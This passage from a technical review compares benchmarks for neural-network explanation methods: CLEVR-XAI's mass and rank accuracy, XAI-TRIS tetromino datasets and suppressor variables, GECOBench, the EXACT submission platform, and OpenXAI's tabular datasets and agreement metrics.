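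Osman and colleagues score explanations only where the model's answer was right, for the same reason as QUACKIE. In one scene, the model was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". They think it based its answer on a small brown cylinder. All 11 explanation methods placed their attribution outside the ball and scored 0.0, although the explanations were probably correct.

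In another wrong answer, the model called a small purple block blue. Osman and colleagues suspect that it based this answer on a large blue cube. The plain gradient placed 94% of its attribution on the purple block, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) placed 37% there. If Osman and colleagues are right, the plain gradient gave a worse explanation than LRP despite its higher score.

With 98.2% accuracy, the model can have read the answer off the wrong object in no more than about 4% of the simple questions. The generator chooses the properties of different objects independently, so a model that looked at the wrong object would name the right material by luck only about half the time. Lucky answers are rarer on the colour questions, which have eight possible answers. Restricting the evaluation to those questions changed no method's average rank accuracy by more than 0.05, which supports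 the conclusion that the model rarely used the wrong object.

Samek says "we know exactly what the model has to look at" in *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news article from BIFOLD, his research institute in Berlin. The model's accuracy supports this for the object as a whole, but it does not show which part of the object the model used or whether it also used other parts of the image.

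### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Osman and colleagues introduced two overlap metrics. Let R be the attribution of a pixel, after the colour channels have become one non-negative score, and let K be the number of pixels in the mask. Then

relevance mass accuracy = (sum of R inside the mask) / (sum of R over the whole image)

relevance rank accuracy = (number of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask) / K

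The two can disagree. In the following example, the image has nine pixels and the mask consists of the two in bold.

| Row of pixels | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Top | **8**, **0**, 2 | **3**, **3**, 2 |
| Middle | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |

Attribution A has a mass accuracy of 8/10, or 0.8, but a rank accuracy of 0.5, because one of its two highest pixels is outside the mask. Attribution B has a rank accuracy of 1, but its mass accuracy is 6/20, or 0.3, because it has small scores across the whole background.

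Rank accuracy treats every pixel of the object as relevant. But a model can determine an object's colour from a few pixels, and a faithful attribution would mark only those. The queried object covers 428 pixels on average, so if the model used 50 of them, most of the ranking used to compute the metric would be noise. Osman and colleagues make the same objection to intersection over union, which is higher when an attribution fills the object's whole outline. Mass accuracy avoids the problem because attribution on any part of the object counts in full.

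### Pooling over colour channels

Most explanation methods give each pixel three scores, for red, green and blue. Pooling combines them into one score, just as the sum or max combines word scores in QUACKIE. Arras published the scoring code, which applies six pooling rules. The table shows each rule's result for a pixel with the scores 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and the average accuracies from the 2020 version, with the queried object as the mask.

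| Rule | Example pixel | Integrated Gradients, mass | LRP, mass | Integrated Gradients, rank | LRP, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Sum of squares | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
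| Sum, with negative results set to zero | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The second and third rules order the pixels identically, so their rank accuracies are the same. But leaving out the square root raises the mass accuracy of Integrated Gradients from 0.39 to 0.68. Squaring makes large scores larger relative to small ones. In the nine-pixel example, it would raise the mass accuracy of attribution A from 0.80 to 0.94 and that of B from 0.30 to 0.39, without adding any information. If high scores tend to fall on the right object, cubing them would raise mass accuracy further.

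LRP scores higher than Integrated Gradients in every row of the table, where both methods use the same rule. The order can reverse when they use different rules. Integrated Gradients with the sum of squares (0.68) has a higher mass accuracy than LRP with any of the other five rules.

When the mask covers all objects, whether LRP or Integrated Gradients scores higher depends on the pooling rule, even when both use the same one. LRP has the higher mass accuracy under five rules, for instance 0.84 against 0.78 with the largest absolute value. Integrated Gradients scores higher under the sum of squares, with 0.97 against 0.90.

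All six rules also remove either the signs of the scores or the negative scores themselves. When a rule removes only the signs, a pixel that counted strongly against the model's answer can raise the mass accuracy as much as one that counted in its favor.

### Results for 11 methods

For the 2022 results, Osman and colleagues chose the pooling rule and settings that scored best for each method and metric on the simple questions, with the queried object as the mask. The scores in the first two columns below are therefore slightly optimistic.

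Excitation Backprop is a form of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Guided Backprop and Deconvnet change how the gradient passes through ReLU layers. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this enlarged map by the Guided Backprop map.

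| Method | Colour questions, queried object: mass | Colour questions, queried object: rank | Simple questions, all objects: mass | Complex questions, Unique: mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
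| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| VarGrad | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Input × gradient | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Deconvnet | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Random scores (estimate) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The last row is an estimate from the average mask sizes. Random scores should have an accuracy about equal to the fraction of the image that the mask covers, on either metric.

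The methods rank in the same order by mass accuracy on the complex questions as on the colour questions. This is reassuring because nobody tuned the settings on the complex questions, although both sets use the same scenes and model.

Samek helped to develop LRP, and told BIFOLD that he was "extremely happy" with its result. Tuning every method reduces the risk of an unfair advantage, but an independent group has more reason to search for good settings for LRP's competitors. The two versions of the paper also use the name "LRP" for different variants, so a table that combined their results would contain two different methods called LRP. The 2020 variant was equivalent to Excitation Backprop, and its rank accuracy of 0.69 on the simple questions matches Excitation Backprop's 2022 score. The 2022 variant uses a different rule in the input layer and reached 0.72.

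Grad-CAM scores low largely because its maps have low resolution. In this network, each map has only 7 × 7 cells, and each cell covers about 330 pixels of the 128 × 128 image, while a small queried object covers 189 pixels on average. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55 for objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

Integrated Gradients scores 0.97 partly because of its baseline. Osman and colleagues used the average colour of the CLEVR images, which is close to the background grey, so background pixels barely differ from the baseline and get scores near zero even if the model uses them. In the 2020 version, switching to a black baseline lowered the mass accuracy on the queried object from 0.68 to 0.26. Most photographs have no single background colour, so such a suitable baseline would rarely be available for them.

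The results contradict earlier tests in which researchers randomised a model's weights and checked whether the explanations changed. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed those tests, while Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Another study had argued that LRP and Guided Backprop hardly depend on a network's later layers. Here the question enters the network only after the convolutional layers, so a method that did not depend on the later layers could not identify which of six or seven objects the question was about. LRP did identify the object, at least in this network of 12 layers. But this shows only that LRP finds the right object, because an explanation that looked the same for a question about an object's shape and one about its colour would get the same score for both.

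### Larger masks, missing objects and the background

A larger mask makes it easier for an attribution to score well. On the complex questions, the average Unique mask covers 5% of the image, the Union mask 12% and the All Objects mask 16%. Grad-CAM's mass accuracy roughly doubles from the smallest of these masks to the largest, from 0.15 to 0.34, while the score of a random attribution triples.

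Object size also affects the order of the methods. For queried objects of more than 1,000 pixels, Guided Grad-CAM has a higher rank accuracy (0.68) than Integrated Gradients (0.65), although its rank accuracy is slightly lower across all simple questions. Osman and colleagues point out that large objects are also easier for the model, so the higher scores may partly come from more certain predictions.

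The smaller masks omit objects that the model may have to rule out. To answer "How many red cubes are there?", it has to establish that the other objects are not red cubes, and if the answer to "Is there a red cube?" is "no", the evidence is spread over the whole scene. Osman and colleagues excluded counting questions from the scoring because the model answered them less accurately, and existence questions with the answer "no" because no object matches. The results therefore give little evidence about how well the methods explain predictions that depend on something being absent.

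Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *GridVQA-X*, with questions about flat shapes on a grid, such as whether any red circle is to the left of a blue pentagon. They argue that changing any object other than the circles and the pentagon cannot change the answer, which would prove that only those objects belong in the ground truth. But this holds only for changes that do not create a new match. If the answer is "no", turning a green square to the left of the pentagon into a red circle changes it to "yes".

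The background may also carry information. An object's shadow can reveal its shape, and Osman and colleagues acknowledge that their masks leave shadows out. They kept shadows in the images for realistic lighting. They also argue that objects vary in position and often hide one another, which forces the model to rely on the objects themselves. That is plausible for colour, but a shape is visible only by contrast with its surroundings, so some attribution just outside an object's edge may be correct. Shrinking the masks to the model's input size added a thin border, which allows for this slightly.

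### Did the model use the objects in the mask?

Belsare and colleagues object that CLEVR-XAI cannot show whether a model reached its answer by reasoning or by a shortcut. For the question about the red circle, a model might answer by detecting red circles anywhere, regardless of the pentagon. They made two datasets to test this. In one, some red circles are always in the wrong place, so the shortcut gives wrong answers. In the other, red circles appear only where they satisfy the question, so the shortcut always works. They trained the same architecture on each and found that widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish the two models.

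The objection is strongest for the relational questions in CLEVR-XAI, whose masks include objects that serve only to locate another object. It matters less for the simple questions, where the model has to find the queried object to answer reliably. Because a program generates CLEVR's scenes, researchers could also test the masks directly by rendering a scene again with one object outside the mask in a new colour and checking that the model's answer stays the same.

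In *BEAM* (2027, presented at a conference in August 2026), Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues criticise "guessed" ground truths in general. As in *AttributionLab*, they design both the network and the images, so that each pixel's contribution is known exactly. The methods they tested highlighted every instance of a concept even when only some instances affected the output. The methods also failed to explain predictions that depended on the absence of a feature, the case that CLEVR-XAI excludes.

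### Later uses of the metrics and the scenes

The two metrics are also used outside CLEVR. The *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* for Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, lists both. *xaitimesynth* (2026) applies them to artificial time series in which the relevant time steps are known. The EXACT platform has a related metric called Importance Mass Accuracy.

Other researchers use the CLEVR-XAI metrics with masks drawn by people. *Extremal Contours* (2025) computes both metrics on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO photographs, using boxes or outlines around the objects. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures rank accuracy against regions that experts marked. But a model may well use the background of a photograph, so a high score there is evidence that the explanation is plausible rather than faithful.

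The *CLEVR-XAI* page has the masks and a link to the scoring code, but lists the code for producing explanations of the Relation Network as still to be released. Without that code, other researchers have to train their own model, so their results differ from the published ones for reasons unrelated to the explanation method.

*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) also changed the task. It dropped the questions and trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, to predict whether most objects in a scene were metal or rubber, with 91.5% accuracy. Katakam used the All Objects masks because several objects matter for this task, although these masks also include objects of the less common material. Integrated Gradients, with a black baseline, placed 15.1% of its attribution inside the masks, compared with 97% in the original benchmark. Random scores placed 15.4% inside them, and no method exceeded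 16.9%.

Katakam reports that his new method, AGOP-Weighted, beat Integrated Gradients by 18% on another overlap metric, intersection over union. AGOP-Weighted scored 0.129 and Integrated Gradients 0.109, but random attributions scored 0.130.

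## XAI-TRIS and EXACT: known patterns, suppressor variables and a platform that runs submissions

CLEVR's objects stand on an almost uniform grey surface, so the background gives a network little help. In a photograph, the background can help, for instance by showing how strongly the scene is lit and therefore how bright an object should look. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built image datasets whose background contains no information about the label but can still help a model classify the image. They count any attribution to that background as an error. Other researchers would count some of it as correct, because the model uses those pixels.

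### Tetrominoes in noise

Each image is 64 × 64 pixels, in shades of grey, and contains a tetromino, one of the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. Let a be an image of the shape (1 inside it, 0 elsewhere) and n an image of random noise. XAI-TRIS combines them in one of two ways:

additive: x = α · R(H(a)) + (1 − α) · G(n)

multiplicative: x = (1 − α · R(H(a))) × G(n)

H slightly blurs the shape's edges, and α controls how visible the shape is. R moves and rotates the shape in one of the four problems and does nothing in the others. G either leaves the noise unchanged or blurs it heavily.

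| Problem | What separates the two classes | Formula | Pixels in the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | a T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right | additive | both positions |
| MULT | the same | multiplicative | both positions |
| RIGID | a T or an L, anywhere and in any of four rotations | additive | the shape in the image |
| XOR | both shapes, with equal signs or with opposite signs | additive | both shapes |

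In XOR, a shape with a negative sign is darker than its surroundings instead of brighter. The masks for LIN and MULT cover both positions because a missing T is as informative as a visible L.

Each problem comes with three backgrounds. WHITE is noise in which every pixel is independent. CORR is the same noise blurred, so neighbouring pixels have similar values. IMAGENET replaces the noise with greyscale photographs. This makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images each.

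Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on every dataset, and a linear model on LIN. They chose α so that the models averaged at least 80% accuracy. They scored explanations only on images that every suitable model had classified correctly, so the models share the same test images, unlike QUACKIE's two models.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose the label z is either −1 or 1, and a model receives two measurements:

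x₁ = z + n

x₂ = n

The noise n is independent of z. If z = −1 and n = 2.5, then x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 2.5. A rule based only on the sign of x₁ would get this case wrong, and one based only on x₂ would be no better than guessing. But x₁ − x₂ always equals z, so the best linear rule gives x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ is unrelated to the label. A feature like x₂, which helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

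Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will still use age to work out whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual.

The CORR backgrounds contain many suppressors. Because the noise is smooth, a pixel just outside the tetromino has nearly the same noise as a pixel just inside it, so a model can subtract one from the other. The accuracies suggest that the models do something like this. On LIN, all three models reached 88 to 90% with white noise and at least 99.9% with correlated noise, even though Clark and colleagues made the shape fainter with correlated noise (α = 0.02 instead of 0.03). Some of the subtraction could happen inside the mask, which includes the shape's blurred border. Scrambling the pixels outside the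 mask and measuring the fall in accuracy would show how much the models depend on those pixels.

### Two meanings of "correct"

The table shows how several methods explain the output −1 in the case above, where x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 2.5. The conditional SHAP values are calculated on the assumption that n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
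| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, interventional | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| SHAP, conditional | −0.32 | −0.68 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. Here the output equals z, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ gets zero. Both versions of SHAP give x₂ the larger score, even the conditional version, which Chen and colleagues called true to the data. Once x₁ is known, x₂ has a large effect because it shows how much of x₁ is noise.

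In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a more general version of this case, in which the features share only part of their noise. Most of the methods they studied give the suppressor a nonzero score, and so do faithfulness tests that delete a feature and measure the loss in accuracy. Deleting x₂ worsens the predictions of the model above, so a deletion test will reward an explanation that marks x₂.

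Haufe and colleagues see this as a failure of both the methods and the tests. They require that any feature a method marks as important be statistically related to the label, which they call the statistical association property. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Of the four rows, only Pattern meets this standard.

The opposing view is that an explanation is correct if it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes interventional SHAP as faithful in this sense. On this view, a score of zero for x₂ would be wrong for the model x₁ − x₂, which uses x₂.

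The two sides have different changes in mind when they ask whether x₂ matters. If the noise drops from 2.5 to 0, x₁ becomes −1, x₂ becomes 0, and the output stays at −1. Haufe and colleagues are thinking of this kind of change when they write that the model is invariant to the suppressor. But if the sensor for x₂ fails and reports 0, x₁ is still 1.5 and the output jumps from −1 to 1.5, which an engineer who had relied on Pattern would not have expected.

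Haufe and colleagues base their argument on what people want to do with explanations. A hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex in order to remove its influence from another feature, as x₁ − x₂ removes the noise. An auditor who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that the model discriminates. A high score for a suppressor would also mislead a scientist searching for the causes of a disease. Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve all these purposes.

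This makes the dispute largely one about purposes, and both answers are useful. However, the association rule has its own weakness on XOR. In both classes, the T and the L are each bright in half the images and dark in the other half, so no single pixel of either shape is related to the label. Only the combination of the two shapes determines the class. A method that strictly followed the rule would mark nothing in the image. Clark and colleagues mistakenly state that their mask for XOR agrees with the single-feature rule, although they also allow features associated with the label "by construction".

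If the published rule were changed to count features that are informative in combination with others, it would also count suppressors as important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier study from the same group, notes that the suppressor x₂ becomes dependent on the label once x₁ is known. Any rule that accepts the XOR pixels and rejects x₂ has to be more complicated than the published one.

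XAI-TRIS scores on the WHITE and CORR backgrounds should therefore be interpreted differently. The WHITE background is independent noise, which cannot help an ideal model, so both sides would expect the attribution to fall inside the mask. On CORR, even a perfectly faithful explanation would lose points if the model uses the background.

### Three metrics, and models that use half the pattern

Clark and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and apply three overlap metrics, two of which CLEVR-XAI uses under other names. Precision is the same as CLEVR-XAI's rank accuracy, and Importance Mass Accuracy (IMA), the share of all importance that lies inside the mask, is the same as its relevance mass accuracy.

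The third metric uses the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). It treats the importance as a heap of earth and finds the cheapest way to move it until it covers the mask evenly:

EMD score = 1 − (average distance the importance has to move) / (largest distance between two pixels)

The largest distance in these images is about 89 pixels. Unlike the other metrics, the EMD score distinguishes a near miss from a distant one.

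A model may need only part of the mask. On LIN, it can look for the T alone and answer "L" whenever the T is missing. A correct explanation of this model would mark only the T's position. Clark and colleagues say that such an explanation deserves full marks, and acknowledge that Precision and the EMD score do not quite give them. The gap can be large. Suppose that the centres of the two shapes are a quarter of the image's width and height away from their corners, and ignore the blurred borders. The scores are then roughly as follows:

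| Metric | Correct explanation of a model that uses only the T | Importance spread evenly over the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| EMD score | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| IMA | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Moving half of the importance about 45 pixels from the T to the L gives a larger EMD than gathering evenly spread importance from the whole image. The EMD score therefore ranks a correct explanation below a useless one. When Clark and colleagues tested partial explanations on a smaller 8 × 8 pattern, one that covered part of the pattern scored better than one that traced its outline. The problem is most serious when the mask consists of two distant parts, as in LIN, MULT and XOR.

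IMA does not have this problem, but it does not penalize an explanation for what it leaves out. An explanation that always marked only one pixel, in the middle of the T's position, would get a perfect IMA on every LIN image, whatever the model did.

### Results against random maps and edge filters

Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods, mostly with default settings, and four baselines that don't use the model: random values, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace filters, two standard ways to highlight edges.

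No method was best across the problems, and many often failed to do significantly better than the baselines. Scores were usually lower on CORR than on WHITE, most clearly for IMA on RIGID. Clark and colleagues, whose rule assigns importance to the shape, had predicted this because the methods give some of that importance to suppressors. The lower scores do not show that the methods describe the models incorrectly.

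On RIGID and XOR with correlated backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every explanation method, probably because the background is so smooth that the tetromino has the only sharp edges in the image. A filter can then find the shape without using the model. An explanation method that behaved like an edge filter would also do well here, so a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a method explains the model. Clark and colleagues advise caution about RIGID, where they had to make the shapes very visible before the models could learn the task.

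A low score can also result from a method's settings. LIME rarely produced a sensible map on the 64 × 64 images but did better on the 8 × 8 ones. With default settings, it probably tests the model on too few altered images to separate the effects of 4,096 pixels.

On RIGID with a correlated background, the fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and the convolutional network 100%, yet their explanations differed widely in quality. Clark and colleagues warn that users may not expect this from two equally good models. But if the networks solve the task in different ways, faithful explanations should differ. For example, a convolutional network can recognise a shape wherever it appears, while a fully connected one has to learn each position separately.

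Two methods designed to ignore suppressors, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did well on LIN and best of all on XOR, but poorly when the shape moved. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, proposed another, PatternLocal. It starts from a local linear model such as LIME's and applies that model to training images similar to the image being explained. A feature's score is its covariance with the linear model's output. Gjølbye and colleagues use this output rather than the true label because the label would "explain the task, not the model".

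Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods they tested on XAI-TRIS. They tuned the settings of all methods on validation images from the same datasets, for which masks exist. A user with a real model has no masks to tune on, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

### Do attributions follow what the model learned?

The success of the edge filters raises the question of whether explanation methods respond mainly to conspicuous parts of an image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained convolutional networks in three settings:

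- confounded: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark
- balanced: half of each class has it
- no watermark: no training image has it

The confounded networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC (the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat) was 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For five explanation methods in all three settings, the ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not. The watermark's presence accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio. When they compared only the confounded and balanced networks, the training setting accounted for 2 to 3%.

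Some of this importance may be faithful, because a balanced network may use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture behind it. The watermark also affected the networks trained without watermarks, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones. But the confounded and balanced networks used the watermark very differently, and the attributions barely showed this difference. That is a problem for anyone using these methods to find shortcuts, whichever definition of correctness they prefer.

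Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The networks classified the images about as well as before, but for two methods, including one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. This is understandable for methods that compare the image with a baseline of zero, because the baseline changes from black to white and a watermark that brightens the image now brings its pixels closer to it. Integrated Gradients benefited from a similar effect in CLEVR-XAI, where the baseline matched the grey background.

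### GECOBench: the same rule applied to words

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied the association rule to text in *GECOBench*. They wrote female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The model has to identify which version a sentence is, and the altered words are the ground truth, so GECOBench, unlike QUACKIE, has a ground truth for each word.

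The design makes it easy to check that a model uses these words. The three versions of a sentence differ only in these words, so a model that ignored them would be right a third of the time. BERT was right at least 98.7% of the time after Wilming and colleagues adapted it to the task.

A harder dataset changes only the words that refer to the sentence's subject. The male version is then "He touches the heart of his Aunt", in which "Aunt" no longer gives any information about the label. BERT's accuracy was still 90 to 99%, depending on how much of the network Wilming and colleagues had retrained. A model needs the rest of the sentence to work out which words refer to the subject, so a faithful explanation might give some credit to words outside the ground truth.

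Wilming and colleagues added up the scores of word pieces such as "bench" and "mark", then scored the explanations by mass accuracy. Most methods stayed below 0.25 on the harder dataset but often exceeded it on the easier one. Integrated Gradients was the best explanation method for every version of BERT.

A variant of Pattern that computes the covariance between each word's frequency weight and the label outperformed all the other methods. This variant never uses the model, so it would give the same scores for a model that had learned nothing. It can still rank first because the ranking measures how well a method identifies the words that matter for the task. Wilming and colleagues say they do not expect any explanation method to be perfect on GECOBench, because agreement with the data is only one of several goals.

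They also found higher scores when they retrained BERT's embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. They attribute this to gender bias left over from BERT's original training. Another possible cause is that a retrained embedding layer can separate "she" from "he" at the start of the network, which may make those words easier for any method to find.

The group has not published a comparable benchmark for tabular data. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Haufe and colleagues list their own datasets of images, brain scans and texts, but none of tables. They do mention PatternGAM, which extends Pattern to generalised additive models (models that add up a separate curve for each feature).

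### EXACT: upload the method, not the scores

Published results for these datasets cover only the methods that each paper's authors chose to test. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, designed a web platform to which other researchers could add their own. Every dataset is a "challenge" with its own leaderboard, and a submission goes through these steps:

1. The user downloads the training and validation data, a trained model and a code template.
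2. The user writes a function that takes a model and images and returns attributions, then uploads it.
3. The platform starts a container, a sealed-off software environment, and runs the function there on test images that the user has never seen.
4. The platform computes Precision, the EMD score and IMA, and enters the results on the leaderboard.

Because the platform supplies the models, all methods listed for a given model explain the same predictions. The platform also runs the code itself, which prevents users from reporting scores that their method did not achieve. Clark and colleagues planned to fill the leaderboards with the results of up to 16 existing methods, so that new methods could be compared with them from the start.

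They had tested the prototype only on XAI-TRIS, but planned to add two more image datasets. One consists of brain scans from 1,007 healthy adults with artificial lesions added, and the task is to classify the lesions as round or irregular. The other consists of 8 × 8 images in which a suppressor, a second pattern unrelated to the label, overlaps the informative pattern. The suppressor's exact position is known, unlike in XAI-TRIS. They aimed to add text and tabular challenges later.

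Hiding the test images does little to prevent cheating on three of the four XAI-TRIS problems. In LIN, MULT and XOR, the mask is the same for every image, and anyone can generate it with the public code. A submitted function could ignore the model, return the mask and receive perfect scores. A developer might also move towards this unintentionally by tuning a method on the validation data. RIGID is harder to exploit because the shape moves, although a program trained to find tetrominoes would succeed there too. One remedy would be to run each submission on a second model that uses only part of the pattern and check that the explanation changes accordingly.

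Clark and colleagues announced that the platform would run on public servers at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national metrology institute, but no public server or live leaderboard appears to have followed. The code is available as braindatalab's *evalXai* (2024), with instructions for running the platform on one's own computer but no published release and no address for a shared server. A researcher can use EXACT to score a method locally, but the resulting leaderboard exists only on that computer.

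## OpenXAI: tabular data and a leaderboard whose ground truth picks the winner

A model can reach high accuracy through features other than those that generated the labels, even on a table, which has far fewer columns than an image has pixels. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised this problem in 2021, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, about neural networks that classify graphs (points joined by links, such as people and their contacts).

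*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) gives a tabular version. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model may rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly marks C and D would then score badly against a ground truth of A and B.

Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) cites a warning from Faber and colleagues that a benchmark that accepts only one of several valid ground truths can make an explanation look weaker than it is.

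### SynthGauss: ten clusters with ten rules

OpenXAI is a software library for testing explanation methods on tabular data, together with a public leaderboard. Agarwal and colleagues wanted a synthetic dataset on which an accurate model would have to use the intended features. Their generator, SynthGauss, works as follows with its standard settings:

1. It places the centres of ten clusters far apart in a space of 20 features. The centre of cluster 1 has the value 6 on feature 1 and 0 on all others, the centre of cluster 2 has the value 6 on feature 2, and so on.
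2. It scatters points around each centre, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 on every feature.
3. For each cluster, it draws a mask that makes each feature relevant with a probability of 25%, and a weight between −1 and 1 for each feature.
4. It computes each point's label from the weighted sum of the features that are relevant in its cluster.

The mask is the ground truth for every point in the cluster. Features vary independently within a cluster, so an irrelevant feature cannot stand in for a relevant one. It also cannot be a suppressor variable, because a suppressor must share noise with another feature.

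Agarwal and colleagues add a theorem that if the features are independent, the clusters are well separated and each cluster has a unique ground truth, then the most accurate model will follow that ground truth. To prove it by contradiction, they suppose that the most accurate model ranks the features differently from the ground truth in some cluster, then assert that a model with the right ranking would be more accurate.

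That assertion needs an argument, because different models can be equally accurate. Suppose feature 1 is relevant in cluster 1 with a weight of 0.8, and the label is 1 whenever the weighted sum is positive. Feature 1 is about 6 in that cluster, so it adds about 4.8 to the sum, while random variation typically shifts the sum by about 1.5. Nearly every point in the cluster then has the label 1, and a model that always outputs 1 there is almost perfect without using the ranking of the relevant features.

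SynthGauss also fails the theorem's first condition, because its features are independent only within each cluster. Across the whole dataset, a value near 6 on feature 1 means the point is in cluster 1, so feature 2 is probably near 0. A model must also identify a point's cluster to apply the right rule, and features 1 to 10 carry that information even where the mask marks them as irrelevant. A faithful explanation might therefore assign them some importance.

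Finally, the theorem covers only the most accurate model, although the main text extends it to "any accurate model". In the first version of the paper, a neural network reached 92% accuracy on SynthGauss and a logistic regression reached 83%. The logistic regression uses one weight per feature for the whole dataset, so it cannot match ten different masks.

These gaps don't affect the published agreement scores, which do not use the masks. Agarwal and colleagues take the coefficients of the logistic regression as the ground truth for every dataset. This avoids Faber and colleagues' objection, because the coefficients describe the trained model rather than the data. But it works only for models that can be interpreted directly, so the neural networks have no agreement scores, even on SynthGauss.

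### Datasets, models and submissions

OpenXAI supplies a logistic regression and a neural network for each dataset. The networks have two hidden layers of 100 units. These are the datasets and test accuracies in the first version:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Prediction | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthGauss | 5,000 | 20 | artificial label | 83.0% | 92.0% |
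| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | good or bad credit risk | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | repayment of a home-equity credit line | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| COMPAS | 18,876 | 7 | violent crime if released on bail | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | 13 | income above $50,000 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 102,209 | 10 | financial distress within two years | 94.1% | 95.0% |

On the real datasets, the neural network is at most three percentage points more accurate than the logistic regression. The simpler model is therefore a reasonable choice for predictions, but testing explanations of it does not replace testing explanations of a neural network.

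To add a method, a researcher writes a function that takes a model and a batch of inputs and returns one score per feature. They then load a supplied model, run the method and compute the metrics with OpenXAI's software. They submit the average metric scores and standard errors through an online form, with a summary and a link to the code. The OpenXAI team checks the code and results before adding a row to the leaderboard.

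EXACT was designed to run submitted code on hidden images. OpenXAI's data and models, by contrast, are public, so researchers can tune a method on the same test rows that produce its score. For the logistic regressions, they can score even higher by returning the model's coefficients.

### The agreement metrics

Most of the ground-truth metrics compare the K features with the largest absolute scores to the K features with the largest absolute coefficients. In this invented example, K is 3.

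| Feature | Coefficient | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The top three are A, B and C by coefficient, and A, C and D in the explanation.

- Feature agreement is the share of the top features that both lists contain. A and C are in both, so it is 2/3.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position. Only A has it, so the score is 1/3.
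- Sign agreement requires the same sign instead. Only C has it, so the score is again 1/3.
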